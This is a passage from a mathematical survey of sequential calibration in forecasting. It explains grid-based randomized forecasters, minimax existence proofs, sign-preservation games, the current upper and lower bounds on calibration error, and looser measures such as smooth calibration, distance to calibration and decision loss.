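Zhang gives the same two terms without the constants. The first is the error from rounding forecasts to a grid, which shrinks as the grid gets finer. The second grows with m because errors can build up separately at each grid point. Their sum is smallest when m is about T<sup>1/3</sup>, which gives a bound of 1.5 T<sup>2/3</sup>.

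For 1,000 forecasts, this means ten cells and an expected K(T) of at most 150, compared with the 500 that an adversary can force on any deterministic forecaster. For a million forecasts, it means 100 cells and an average error of at most 0.015. Researchers have since found methods whose error grows slightly more slowly than T<sup>2/3</sup>.

The expectation is over the forecaster's own random draws, so an unlucky run can exceed the bound. The outcomes don't have to be random. Choosing m requires knowing T. If T is unknown, the forecaster can start with a short horizon and restart with one twice as long each time the horizon ends, which raises the bound only by a constant factor.

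Foster proved his result using David Blackwell's 1956 theorem about repeated games in which the payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single one. Here the numbers are the residuals, which can be pictured as the coordinates of a point. An adversary that could always push the point directly away from the origin would move it a distance proportional to T. The forecaster chooses probabilities that make the average push sideways, so the distance grows only like √T, as in a random walk. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (Mannor and Stoltz, 2009) uses the same theorem for events with any finite number of possible outcomes.

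Foster and Hart remove the leftover term differently, by basing the probabilities on the average error at each point, which is its residual divided by the number of forecasts made there. If the +3 at 0.6 came from 30 forecasts and the −2 at 0.7 from 10, the average errors are 0.1 and −0.2, and the probability of stating 0.6 becomes 2/3 instead of 0.4. In the long run, the calibration error per forecast is at most half the grid spacing. No method can guarantee a smaller error on the same grid, because the adversary can make events happen at a rate halfway between the two lowest grid points.

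### Hart's minimax proof

Hart found a shorter proof in 1995 by asking what the forecaster could do if it knew the adversary's strategy. Even if that strategy were random and depended on the history, the forecaster could calculate the probability q<sub>t</sub> that the next outcome is 1 and state the midpoint nearest to q<sub>t</sub>.

Two sources of error remain. Rounding costs at most 1/(2m) per forecast, or T/(2m) in total. The rest is chance. The differences y<sub>t</sub> − q<sub>t</sub> average zero whatever came before, and each has a variance of at most 1/4, so at a midpoint used n times they typically add up to no more than ½√n. The total over all m midpoints is largest when the forecaster uses them equally often, which gives

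$$\mathbb{E}[K(T)]\le\frac{T}{2m}+\frac12\sqrt{mT}$$

With m = T<sup>1/3</sup>, the bound is T<sup>2/3</sup>. A thousand forecasts on a ten-point grid therefore have an expected average error of at most 0.1. Hart shows that a more careful estimate of the variance reduces the number of forecasts needed for this guarantee from 1,000 to 760.

So far the forecaster has had information it won't have in the real game. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem removes the need for it. The theorem applies to games in which each player has finitely many deterministic strategies and may choose among them at random. This game qualifies because it has T rounds, two outcomes and m possible forecasts. Suppose that for every strategy of the adversary, including random ones, the forecaster has some reply that keeps the expected error at or below v. The theorem then implies that a single randomized strategy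 does so against every adversary. The replies above satisfy the condition with v = T<sup>2/3</sup>, so a strategy with that guarantee exists.

The step would fail without randomization. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. That player can always win if told the other's choice in advance, but neither heads nor tails wins against both choices. Similarly, a deterministic forecaster could do well against any adversary whose plan it knew, but whatever plan the forecaster chooses, some adversary can defeat it.

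Hart's proof doesn't specify the strategy, and Zhang calls it primarily an existence argument. A forecaster would need a rule for every possible history, and a ten-point grid already allows 20<sup>9</sup>, or about 512 billion, histories before the tenth round. A more compact description may exist, but the proof doesn't provide one. The grid algorithm has a slightly worse constant, 1.5 instead of 1, but it only has to check a table with m entries in each round.

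### Stating two values instead of drawing one

Gupta and Ramdas change the game so that the forecaster needs no randomness. The forecaster may state two values at most 1/m apart, or equivalently a narrow interval. The adversary sees both values and then chooses the outcome. The upper value is recorded if the event happens and the lower value if it doesn't, so the forecaster is always judged by the value nearer to the outcome.

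Their algorithm uses the same table of excesses and deficits. When a cell's frequency is good enough, the forecaster states its midpoint alone. Otherwise, it finds a cell with an excess directly below one with a deficit and states both midpoints instead of picking one at random. In the earlier example, it states "0.6 to 0.7". A success then counts at 0.7, which had too few successes, and a failure counts at 0.6, which had too many. The sum of squares falls from 13 to 11.89 or 9.76, the lower figure in each row of the table. Either outcome reduces the error, whereas the random draw only limits its growth on average.

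As a result, no excess or deficit ever goes above 1, and

$$K(T)\le\frac{T}{2m}+m$$

For 1,000 forecasts and ten cells, the bound is 60, compared with 150 for the grid algorithm. Gupta and Ramdas keep m fixed as T grows, so the average error beyond the rounding allowance of 1/(2m) shrinks in proportion to 1/T. They prove that for randomized single forecasts, this excess cannot shrink faster than 1/√T in the worst case.

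They argue that a layperson can use a narrow interval almost as easily as a single number. That may be true of the interval, but the guarantee applies to a value selected after the outcome, and a user has to act before the outcome is known. For example, suppose there are ten cells, and the adversary answers the first forecast in each of the five lower cells with a success and in each of the five upper cells with a failure. It can then make the algorithm alternate between "0.45 to 0.55", after which the event never happens, and "0.45", after which it always does. Both forecasts are counted at 0.45, so the record there shows successes half the time, an error of only 0.05. But someone who read the interval as 0.5, and bet on the event whenever the forecast was above 0.47, would lose every bet after the opening rounds.

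Any fixed rule for turning the interval into one number before the outcome, such as taking the midpoint, produces a deterministic forecast. The proof against deterministic forecasters then applies, and the adversary can again force an error of T/2 on those numbers. With the randomized algorithm, users see the same forecast that enters the record, so their swap regret is still at most 2K(T), a bound that the interval version doesn't guarantee them.

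## How small can the worst-case calibration error be made?

The grid algorithm keeps the expected K(T) to order T<sup>2/3</sup>, and Hart's proof gives the same rate. For two decades nobody could improve on that rate or prove it was the best possible. Results up to October 2026 put the best possible exponent between about 0.544 and 0.663.

### What the bounds mean

An upper bound of order T<sup>c</sup> means that some forecaster keeps its expected K(T) to at most a constant times T<sup>c</sup> against any adversary. A lower bound of order T<sup>c</sup> means that some adversary forces every forecaster, even one that knows the adversary's plan, to have an expected K(T) of at least a constant times T<sup>c</sup>. The constants don't depend on T, and papers often don't calculate them, so these bounds describe how fast the error grows rather than how large it is.

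A lower bound doesn't imply that every sequence is hard to forecast. If an event always happens, a forecaster who predicts a probability of 1 every time has a K(T) of 0.

### Fair coins

The simplest adversary tosses a fair coin each round. If the forecaster always says 0.5, K(T) is the distance between the number of heads and T/2, which is about 0.4√T on average.

Other forecasts cannot bring the error below order √T. K(T) adds up absolute gaps, so it is at least as large as the same sum with a sign of our choosing on each gap. For forecasts of 1/2 or more, take expected minus observed successes, and for lower forecasts take observed minus expected:

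$$K(T)\ge\sum_{p_t\ge 1/2}(p_t-y_t)+\sum_{p_t<1/2}(y_t-p_t)\ge\sum_{p_t\ge 1/2}\Bigl(\frac12-y_t\Bigr)+\sum_{p_t<1/2}\Bigl(y_t-\frac12\Bigr)$$

The second inequality holds because replacing any forecast with 1/2 never raises the total. The coin flip does not depend on the forecast, so each term on the right is +1/2 or −1/2 with equal probability whatever the forecaster does, and the right-hand side is a random walk of T steps. Since K(T) cannot be negative, its expected value is at least the expected value of the walk's positive part, which is about 0.2√T.

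### Averaging and cover-ups

Changing coins does not by itself let an adversary force a larger error. Qiao and Valiant consider an adversary that divides the rounds into k = T<sup>1/3</sup> epochs and uses a coin with success probability 1/k in the first, 2/k in the second, and so on. A forecaster who states each coin's true probability makes a chance error of about T<sup>1/3</sup> in each epoch, or T<sup>2/3</sup> in total. But a forecaster who states the overall average, just above 0.5, in every round accumulates error at only one stated probability, so its K(T) is of order √T.

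This forecaster's error is large for most of the game, and the adversary can exploit that. After a quarter of the rounds, the forecasts imply at least T/8 successes, but on average at most T/16 have occurred. If the adversary produces only failures from then on, the gap never closes.

The same trick, which Qiao and Valiant call early stopping, works whenever the error reaches some level B before the end. At that point, either the surpluses of successes or the shortfalls add up to at least B/2. The adversary can preserve a surplus by producing only successes from then on, or a shortfall by producing only failures. So it only has to push the error to B at some point to guarantee an error of at least B/2 at the end.

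The forecaster can also cover up old errors. Suppose a series of fair tosses leaves more successes than expected among the forecasts of 0.5, and a long run of failures follows. The forecaster can keep saying 0.5 until the surplus is gone, even if it knows the event won't happen. If a run of successes followed instead, saying 0.5 would increase the surplus.

The adversary should therefore switch to a coin with probability above 1/2 after a surplus and below 1/2 after a shortfall, which Qiao and Valiant call sidestepping. If it always did this, it would go from 1/2 to 3/4 or 1/4, and halve the remaining range with each later move. After about log₂ T moves, the remaining range would be narrower than 1/T, and the forecaster could use a single value for all of it with almost no added error. With so few separate errors, the adversary could force a total error of at most order √(T log T). To force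 more, it has to let the forecaster cancel some errors so that it can create many more.

### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant reduced this trade-off to a game on a row of cells, in which a pointer plays for the adversary and a labeller plays for the forecaster. In each round, the pointer chooses an empty cell and the labeller puts a plus or a minus in it, which erases every minus to its left and every plus to its right. In this version, the pointer cannot choose the same cell twice. The pointer tries to maximize the number of signs that survive, and the labeller tries to minimize it.

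Here is a game with seven cells and three rounds, showing the board after each round:

| Round | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | | + | | | |
| 2 | | | | + | | − | |
| 3 | | | | + | + | − | |

The pointer starts in the middle, at cell 4, and the labeller answers with a plus. Only a sign further left can erase a plus, so the pointer stays in cells 5 to 7 and chooses the middle one, cell 6. The labeller answers with a minus, which only a sign further right can erase, so the pointer chooses cell 5. All three signs survive. Choosing cell 7 in the last round would have erased the minus in cell 6, and choosing cell 2 would have erased the plus in cell 4.

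The labeller cannot prevent this outcome. If it had put a minus in cell 4, the pointer would have continued with cell 2 and stayed on the left.

Each cell stands for a narrow range of probabilities, which increase from left to right. Choosing a cell stands for an epoch in which the adversary tosses a coin whose probability of success is in that range. A plus means that the forecasts in the range now have a surplus of successes, and a minus means a shortfall. The forecaster can cancel a surplus only when a later coin has a lower probability of success, so a sign placed further left erases a plus. The surviving signs represent errors that the forecaster can no longer undo. In the real game, the tosses influence whether an epoch ends in surplus or shortfall, but letting the labeller choose the sign covers the worst case for the adversary.

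### From surviving signs to T<sup>0.528</sup>

The method above keeps every sign, but it needs 2<sup>t</sup> − 1 cells for t rounds. Qiao and Valiant place more signs by nesting games. Suppose the pointer divides 49 cells into seven blocks of seven. It plays the three-round game on the blocks, and each time it chooses a block, it plays a full three-round game inside that block.

A block's sign is the majority sign among its three signs, so at least two of them match it. If the block's sign survives on the larger board, the matching signs inside the block survive too. All three signs in the last block survive, because no later move can erase them. So at least 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 of the nine signs survive.

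Qiao and Valiant start from 255 cells and eight rounds. With m levels of nesting, there are 255<sup>m</sup> cells and 8<sup>m</sup> rounds, and at least 4.5<sup>m</sup> signs survive. A board of k cells therefore has about k<sup>α</sup> rounds and at least about k<sup>β</sup> surviving signs, where α = 0.375 and β = 0.271.

The adversary then divides its T tosses into k<sup>α</sup> epochs of T/k<sup>α</sup> tosses each and lets the pointer's strategy choose the coins. In each epoch the forecaster can do one of two things:

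- If it mostly states values within about 1/k of the coin's probability, chance produces an error of about √(T/k<sup>α</sup>). About k<sup>β</sup> of these errors survive, for a total of k<sup>β</sup>√(T/k<sup>α</sup>).
- If it mostly states values further away, each forecast adds about 1/k to the error on average. One such epoch adds about T/k<sup>α+1</sup>, which the adversary can preserve by early stopping.

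The forecaster will choose whichever costs less, so the adversary chooses k to make the two equal. This gives k = T<sup>1/(α+2β+2)</sup> and, apart from a logarithmic factor, an error of order

$$T^{\frac{2\beta+1}{\alpha+2\beta+2}}\approx T^{0.528}$$

The exponent is above 1/2 whenever β is greater than α/2, which means more than the square root of the number of signs must survive. Even if a constant fraction of the signs survived k rounds on k cells, this conversion would give only T<sup>3/5</sup>.

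### Reusable cells

*Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) changed two rules. The pointer may choose a cell again once its sign is gone, because a real adversary can return to a probability it has used before. The labeller may keep signs that a move would otherwise have erased.

They proved that this game is linked to calibration in both directions:

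- If the pointer can make order n<sup>β</sup> signs survive n<sup>α</sup> rounds on n cells, an adversary can force a K(T) of order T<sup>(β+1)/(α+2)</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors.
- If the labeller can hold the survivors to order n<sup>1−ε</sup> after n rounds on n cells, for some fixed ε above 0, a forecaster can keep the expected K(T) to order T<sup>2/3−ε/18</sup>.

If the pointer could always save a constant fraction of n signs, α and β would both be 1, and T<sup>2/3</sup> would be the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. In the proceedings of the 2025 ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, Dagan and colleagues showed that the labeller can prevent the pointer from always saving that many, which gave the first improvement on Foster and Vohra's upper bound.

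Like Hart's proof, their proof first assumes that the forecaster knows the probability q<sub>t</sub> of a success in the next round. The only errors left are chance error and the bias from stating a value other than q<sub>t</sub>. If the forecaster uses L different values, the chance error is at most √(LT) on average. Using fewer values than Hart's T<sup>1/3</sup> reduces the chance error but increases the bias, so it helps only if the forecaster can cancel some of that bias later.

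The forecaster therefore uses the labeller's sign to choose a direction of bias that it can probably undo. Suppose q<sub>t</sub> is 0.52 and the labeller has put a plus in that cell. The forecaster then states a slightly lower value, such as 0.45, and builds up a surplus of successes at that value. If q<sub>t</sub> later falls to 0.30, the forecaster states 0.45 again, and the surplus shrinks by 0.15 per round on average. Only the cells with surviving signs keep a large bias. Because the adversary doesn't announce its epochs, the forecaster plays about (log T)² of these games at once, with different cell widths and limits on the bias in each cell.

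### How the labeller erases enough signs

Dagan and colleagues' labeller splits the board in half and runs a copy of its strategy on each side. They wanted to prove that at most about n<sup>a</sup>t<sup>b</sup> signs of each type survive t rounds on n cells, with a + b below 1. If each half receives t/2 requests, adding the bounds for the two halves gives

$$2\Bigl(\frac n2\Bigr)^a\Bigl(\frac t2\Bigr)^b=2^{1-a-b}\,n^a t^b$$

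This is slightly too large, since 2<sup>1−a−b</sup> is above 1. But saving any constant factor would make the proof work for some a + b below 1.

When the pointer spends far more time in one half than the other, the reduction is automatic, because t<sup>b</sup> grows more slowly than t, so adding the b-th powers of two unequal shares gives a smaller sum than an equal split would. When the pointer moves back and forth between the halves, it keeps erasing minuses on the left and pluses on the right.

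The difficult case is a pointer that plays for a long time on the left and then moves to the right for good. Its first move to the right erases all the minuses on the left, and later moves erase nothing there. The labeller therefore places minuses more often on the right. The erased minuses offset the extra ones, and fewer pluses accumulate. The labeller cannot know when the pointer has moved for good, so it guesses, and if the guess is wrong, it restarts with a larger one. Dagan and colleagues proved that this works for some ε above 0 but did not calculate a value.

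### Outcomes chosen in advance

Qiao and Valiant's adversary reacts to the forecasts, but they conjectured that an adversary could force the error above √T without reacting to them. Dagan and colleagues confirmed this with an adversary that can draw all its outcomes before the first forecast, and they raised the lower bound to T<sup>0.54389</sup>. So the error can grow faster than √T even when forecasts don't influence outcomes, as with the weather.

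The smallest interesting version of their strategy has four cells and two rounds. The pointer tosses a coin to choose cell 2 or 3, then tosses again to choose cell 1 or 4. The labeller has to place its first sign before knowing whether cell 1 or cell 4 comes next, so that sign survives half the time whether it is a plus or a minus, while the second and last sign always survives.

In general, for any whole numbers d and k with d ≥ k, the pointer plays s rounds on n cells, where

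$$s=\binom dk,\qquad n=\binom dk\,2^{d-k}$$

and each sign survives with probability at least 2<sup>−k</sup>. When d is large and k is about 15% of d, the resulting exponent is 0.54389.

Part of the improvement comes from converting signs into calibration error more efficiently. In Qiao and Valiant's proof, the adversary stops to preserve the bias from a single epoch of inaccurate forecasts, while in Dagan and colleagues' proof such biases add up over many surviving signs. Applying the newer formula to Qiao and Valiant's nested games would already have given an exponent of about 0.535.

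### An efficient algorithm

Like Hart's proof, Dagan and colleagues' argument shows that a forecaster exists but doesn't give a practical way to compute its forecasts. Their procedure uses the true probability q<sub>t</sub>, which a real forecaster doesn't know. Zhang replaces q<sub>t</sub> with a surrogate mean, a number x that the algorithm chooses and gives to the procedure as if it were the true probability.

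A correction layer chooses x. For each forecast value, it keeps a residual, which is the number of successes minus the sum of the surrogates used when the procedure stated that value. In each round, it uses a copy of the procedure to find which forecast each x on a grid with spacing 1/√T would lead to. It then draws x at random, with probabilities that make the weighted residuals nearly cancel whichever outcome occurs.

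Suppose x = 0.42 gives a forecast of 0.4, with a residual of +3, and x = 0.43 gives a forecast of 0.5, with a residual of −2. As in the grid algorithm, the layer balances these residuals by choosing 0.42 with probability 0.4 and 0.43 with probability 0.6. But here the part that doesn't cancel depends on the distance between the surrogates, only 0.01, rather than the distance between the forecasts. The algorithm can therefore use a very fine grid of surrogates while making few different forecasts.

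The total error is at most the sum of two parts:

- The gap between forecasts and surrogates stays small because Dagan and colleagues' procedure controls it for any sequence of inputs.
- The gap between surrogates and outcomes is of order √(LT) for L forecast values, because the sum of squared residuals grows by no more than a constant per round on average.

Zhang's bound is of order T<sup>2/3−ε/18</sup> log T, with the same unspecified ε as before. The running time is of order T<sup>7/2</sup> log T, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by more than 11. The procedure spends much of this time copying its stored history for each of about √T trial values in every round. Zhang chose simple methods because the aim was only to prove that the running time is polynomial, so a faster version may well exist.

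### The first explicit exponent

*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first upper bound below T<sup>2/3</sup> with an explicit exponent, 0.662942288. It improves both the labeller's strategy and the method for converting it into forecasts.

Dai and Fishelson replace Dagan and colleagues' four-phase strategy with a two-phase one. In phase 1, each half of the board has its own labeller, and the strategy counts the requests in each half. The phase ends once the less-used half's count reaches a set fraction of the busier half's count and is also large enough compared with all requests from earlier cycles.

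Suppose the left half is busier. The request that ends phase 1 then falls on the right and erases every minus on the left. In phase 2, a new labeller with a stronger tendency to place minuses labels the whole board. This lowers the bound on new pluses by a constant factor and raises the bound on new minuses by the same factor, but the erased minuses offset the increase. Phase 2 lasts for a number of requests proportional to the busier half's count, and then the cycle repeats.

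Dai and Fishelson also keep a separate, tighter bound for pluses in the left half and minuses in the right half. Requests in the opposite half can never erase these signs. Once the pointer has visited both halves in a new cycle, they are the only signs left from earlier cycles.

With fewer phases, the proof reduces to a list of inequalities. Dai and Fishelson searched numerically for suitable parameters and then proved that the chosen values satisfy them. The number of surviving signs is at most of order n<sup>0.00825</sup>t<sup>0.95746</sup>. The exponents add up to 0.9657, so ε is about 0.0343. This saving is so small that, when t = n, the board has to become about 600 million times larger to halve the bound on the surviving fraction.

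Their conversion uses only about log T games at once and gives an error of order

$$T^{\frac{2+\varepsilon}{3+2\varepsilon}}$$

The older conversion would have given an exponent of about 0.6648 with the same labelling strategy, so roughly half of the improvement over 2/3 comes from the new conversion.

The argument again relies on the minimax theorem and doesn't provide an efficient forecaster. But Zhang points out that better play in the sign game would also improve the efficient algorithm, so an efficient forecaster with an explicit exponent seems achievable. Both 2026 papers are preprints, and other researchers have had almost no time to check Dai and Fishelson's, which is dated 7 October 2026.

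### The remaining gap

| Result | Type of bound | Order of K(T) | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | Lower | T<sup>1/2</sup> | Chance error at any forecast |
| Qiao and Valiant | Lower | T<sup>0.528</sup> | Nested sign games, adversary reacts to forecasts |
| Dagan and colleagues | Lower | T<sup>0.54389</sup> | Random sign game, outcomes chosen in advance |
| Foster and Vohra | Upper | T<sup>2/3</sup> | Randomized forecasts on a grid |
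| Dagan and colleagues | Upper | T<sup>2/3−ε/18</sup>, ε unspecified | Sign game with reusable cells, existence proof |
| Zhang | Upper | T<sup>2/3−ε/18</sup> log T, ε unspecified | Surrogate means, running time of order T<sup>7/2</sup> log T |
| Dai and Fishelson | Upper | T<sup>0.662942288</sup> | Two-phase labeller, existence proof |

The gap between the exponents of the upper and lower bounds is now about 0.119, down from 0.167 before Qiao and Valiant's result. Most of the reduction came from raising the lower bound.

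Even a complete solution of the sign game might leave a gap between the upper and lower bounds, because the two conversions from the game to calibration can give different exponents. For example, if the labeller could do no better than n<sup>0.9</sup> surviving signs with n cells and n rounds, Dagan and colleagues' adversary would force an error of order T<sup>0.633</sup>, while Dai and Fishelson's conversion could at best guarantee T<sup>0.656</sup>. The adversary might do better with a different number of rounds, but finding the exact exponent will probably also require a tighter link between the game and calibration.

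## How do the bounds change when calibration is defined more loosely or more strictly?

K(T) is hard to keep low partly because it counts the error for each forecast value separately, even when the values are nearly equal. Suppose an event happens on 500 of 1,000 occasions and a forecaster states 0.5 every time, so that K(T) is 0. If the forecaster had instead stated 1,000 slightly different values between 0.499 and 0.501, each value would be used once and miss its outcome by about 0.5, so K(T) would be about 500. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the forecasts improve. If each of these small changes moves the forecast towards the outcome, no user is worse off, but K(T) still rises from 0 to nearly T/2.

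Looser measures of calibration pool nearly equal forecasts or count only errors that worsen a user's decisions. Their worst-case error over T forecasts is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Stricter measures require calibration within groups of cases or for several possible outcomes at once, and their worst-case error can be of order T<sup>2/3</sup> or more.

### Pooling nearly equal forecasts

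The smooth calibration error gives each stated value a weight f(p) between −1 and 1 and takes the largest weighted sum of errors:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(T)=\max_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)$$

The weights on two stated values may differ by no more than the values do. Without this restriction, the largest sum would be K(T), which we get by giving each stated value a weight of 1 or −1 to match the sign of its gap. With the restriction, the weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so opposite gaps at those two values nearly cancel. For the 1,000 distinct forecasts above, the smooth error is at most about 1.5.

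The distance to calibration is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make the record perfectly calibrated, given the outcomes. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposed it as the standard for judging other calibration measures, and *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) applied it to the online game. For the 1,000 forecasts, the distance is at most 1, because moving every forecast to 0.5 would make the record perfectly calibrated.

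The distance never exceeds K(T), since moving all the forecasts at each stated value to the frequency observed there changes them by exactly K(T) in total. It is often smaller, because forecasts with the same value can move to different values. The record of 64 forecasts with a K(T) of 5 needs changes of only about 2.4 in total. In that record, two forecasts of 0 were followed by events, while the groups at 0.25 and 0.5 each had one event too few. Moving one of those two forecasts into each group, shifting both groups slightly, and lowering the top group from 1 to 0.875 makes the record calibrated.

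The smooth calibration error is at most twice the distance from calibration, and the distance is at most twice the smooth error plus a term of order √T.

### A deterministic algorithm

Qiao and Zheng proved that some forecaster keeps the expected distance to calibration at order √T. Their proof uses a minimax argument like Hart's, and finding the forecaster this way requires solving a game whose size is doubly exponential in T. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple algorithm that uses no randomness instead.

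The algorithm keeps a shadow record, which differs slightly from the forecasts it announces. In each round it does three things:

1. On the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1, it finds two neighbouring points where the shadow record has no shortfall of successes at the lower point and no surplus at the upper one.
2. It announces the lower point. (The upper one would do equally well.)
3. Once it learns the outcome, it enters the upper point in the shadow record if the event happened and the lower point if it did not.

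Suppose the shadow record has a surplus of 0.4 successes at 0.6 and a shortfall of 0.3 at 0.7. The algorithm announces 0.6. If the event happens, the success is recorded at 0.7 and removes the shortfall there. If it doesn't, the failure is recorded at 0.6 and turns the surplus of 0.4 into a shortfall of 0.2. As in Gupta and Ramdas's interval method, each entry shifts the residual in the direction opposite to the existing error, so no residual is ever larger than 1. With m + 1 grid points, the shadow record's K(T) is therefore at most m + 1.

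Gupta and Ramdas's forecaster has to announce both values. This one announces a single value, which is never more than 1/m from the value in the shadow record. Moving the announced forecasts to the shadow values costs at most T/m, and calibrating the shadow record costs at most m + 1 more. Choosing m = √T gives

$$\text{distance}\le\frac{T}{m}+m+1=2\sqrt T+1$$

For 10,000 forecasts, the bound is 201, or about 0.02 per forecast. It holds for every sequence of outcomes, with no averaging over random draws.

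This does not contradict the proof that deterministic forecasters fail, because that proof concerns K(T). Suppose the adversary in that proof faces a forecaster that alternates between 0.49 and 0.5. The event always happens after 0.49 and never after 0.5, so K(T) is slightly more than T/2. But changing every 0.49 to 0.5 would calibrate the record while moving the forecasts by an average of only 0.005. The same adversary can still force a K(T) of T/2 on the algorithm of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, but the large errors at neighbouring values offset one another.

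### Why the error cannot stay below √T

Fair coin tosses force a K(T) of order √T, but Qiao and Zheng showed that they don't force errors that large under the looser measures. A forecaster that knows the coin is fair can keep the expected distance to order (log T)<sup>3/2</sup>. If its forecasts of 0.5 have left a surplus of successes, it can forecast 0.51 for a while. Successes then fall short of the forecasts by 0.01 per round on average, and because 0.5 and 0.51 are so close, the shortfall offsets the surplus. Qiao and Zheng proved a lower bound of only T<sup>1/3</sup>, using an adversary that tosses fair coins until the error is large and then repeats one outcome for the remaining rounds.

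Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, raised this to order √T by making the coin depend on the forecaster's past errors. Their adversary tracks S, the total number of successes minus the total expected from all the forecasts so far, and sets a threshold r = √T/3. While S is between −r and r, the event happens with probability

$$q=\frac12+\frac{S}{4r}$$

which stays between 1/4 and 3/4. Once S reaches r or −r, the adversary preserves it by early stopping. Since f may give every forecast the same weight of 1 or −1, the smooth error at the end is at least r.

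If the forecaster always states q, S will often reach the threshold by chance. To prevent this, the forecaster must state more than q when S is positive and less than q when S is negative. But q is already above one half when S is positive and below it when S is negative, so these corrections make the forecasts too extreme, which the weights f(p) = 1/2 − p detect.

With 10,000 forecasts, r is 33.3. Suppose S is 20, so q is 0.65. If the forecaster states 0.66 to lower S by 0.01, this adds (0.5 − 0.66)(0.65 − 0.66) = 0.0016 to the expected weighted sum. With a fair coin, a forecast of 0.51 lowers S by the same amount and adds only 0.0001.

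The proof compares two quantities. Let A be the weighted sum with f(p) = 1/2 − p. In each round before S reaches the threshold, the average changes are

$$\text{in }S^2:\quad q(1-q)+(q-p)^2+2S(q-p)$$

$$\text{in }A:\quad (q-p)^2-\frac{S(q-p)}{4r}$$

The forecaster controls S by making S(q − p) negative, which raises A. Adding 1/(8r) times the first line to the second cancels the S(q − p) term. Since q(1 − q) is at least 3/16, A + S²/(8r) grows by at least 3/(128r) = 9/(128√T) per round on average, whatever the forecaster does. The smooth error is at least as large as A + S²/(8r), because the weights 1 − p and −p are also allowed and S²/(8r) is at most |S|/2.

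If S rarely reaches the threshold, nearly all T rounds contribute and the error is at least about 9√T/128. If S often reaches it, the error in those games is at least √T/3. Combining the two cases gives an expected smooth error of at least 9√T/155 against every forecaster.

Randomizing does not help the forecaster here. For any fixed outcomes, the sums in the proof are on average at least as large with random forecasts as with the averages of those forecasts. The adversary can therefore simulate the game against the average forecasts and fix all its outcomes in advance.

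The growth rate is now known for both measures, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For 10,000 forecasts, the adversary can force an expected distance of at least 2.9, and the algorithm guarantees at most 201. The result comes from a preprint. Ji and Gu report that GPT-6 Astra developed some of the proof ideas under their guidance and that they verified the details themselves.

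### Measuring the loss to users

A low smooth error is useful to people whose actions change gradually with the forecast, but it doesn't protect people who switch actions at a sharp cutoff. With the forecaster that alternates between 0.49 and 0.5, someone who bets on the event when the forecast is at least 0.495, and against it otherwise, would lose every bet. Hu and Wu give examples in which the smooth error or distance is tiny but some user's loss is much larger. Two other measures are defined directly by what users lose.

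**U-calibration**, from Kleinberg and colleagues, compares the forecasts with a constant forecast of the base rate β, the overall frequency of the event. Write a(p) for the action a user would take if the event had probability p. The U-calibration error is the largest total regret of any user with bounded payoffs:

$$\mathrm{UCal}(T)=\max_{U}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[U(a(\beta),y_t)-U(a(p_t),y_t)\bigr]$$

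If the U-calibration error is small, no user would have done much better by ignoring the forecasts and taking one fixed action throughout. But a user might still have done much better by interpreting the forecasts differently. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster gives a probability of 0.25 on half of all occasions, when the event never happens, and 0.75 on the rest, when it always does. The U-calibration error is zero because every user does at least as well with these forecasts as with a constant forecast of 0.5.

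If the company that skips checks above 0.9 received 1,000 answers with these confidence values, it would review all of them at a cost of 1,000, the same as if the system always gave 0.5. With calibrated values of 0 and 1, it would review only the 500 wrong answers, at a cost of 500. The U-calibration error does not measure this difference.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomized algorithm with an expected U-calibration error of order √T, the best possible rate. This error is a maximum over infinitely many users, but for yes-or-no events any bounded payoff is equivalent to a weighted mix of decisions that each have a single cutoff. The error for the worst cutoff is therefore within a factor of 2 of the U-calibration error. According to Hu and Wu, the algorithm makes each user act as if they were running Hedge, a standard method that chooses actions at random and favours those that have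 done best so far.

**Calibration decision loss**, Hu and Wu's own measure, is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could have gained if the forecaster had replaced every stated value with the frequency observed at that value. This gain is always at least as large as the user's swap regret, because the user could then respond differently to two stated values that had led to the same action. Bairaktari and colleagues note that other researchers call the measure "actionable" because a low value guarantees low swap regret in every decision with bounded payoffs.

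Kleinberg and colleagues' bound on swap regret implies that the total decision loss is at most 2K(T), but the loss can be much smaller. A version of Hu and Wu's example with 10,000 forecasts shows why. Suppose the forecaster uses 100 values, spaced 0.01 apart, 100 times each, and the observed frequency for each value differs from it by 0.1. Then K(T) is 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000, so the general bound on the loss is 2,000.

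Suppose a user guesses whether the event will happen and scores 1 point for each right guess. This user makes the worse guess only if the forecast and the observed frequency lie on opposite sides of one half, which is possible only for the 20 or so forecast values within 0.1 of one half. If the forecast is 0.47 and the frequency is 0.57, the user guesses "no" and is right 43% of the time instead of 57%, which loses 14 points over the 100 occasions. The losses across all the values near one half total at most about 200 points, a tenth of the general bound. Other users switch actions at different cutoffs, but only errors near a user's own cutoff affect that user.

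Hu and Wu turned this into an algorithm that predicts about √T distinct values. If it predicts a value n times, the outcome's frequency in those rounds is within order 1/√n of that value. Its total expected decision loss is of order √T log T. Every algorithm has a loss of order at least √T on fair coin tosses, so this bound can be improved by at most a logarithmic factor.

An earlier algorithm by Roth and Shi also limited every user's swap regret, but its bound grew with the number of actions the user had, while Hu and Wu's bound does not. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) attributes the good rate to the yes-or-no outcome, which gives the adversary only two payoff functions to choose from in each round.

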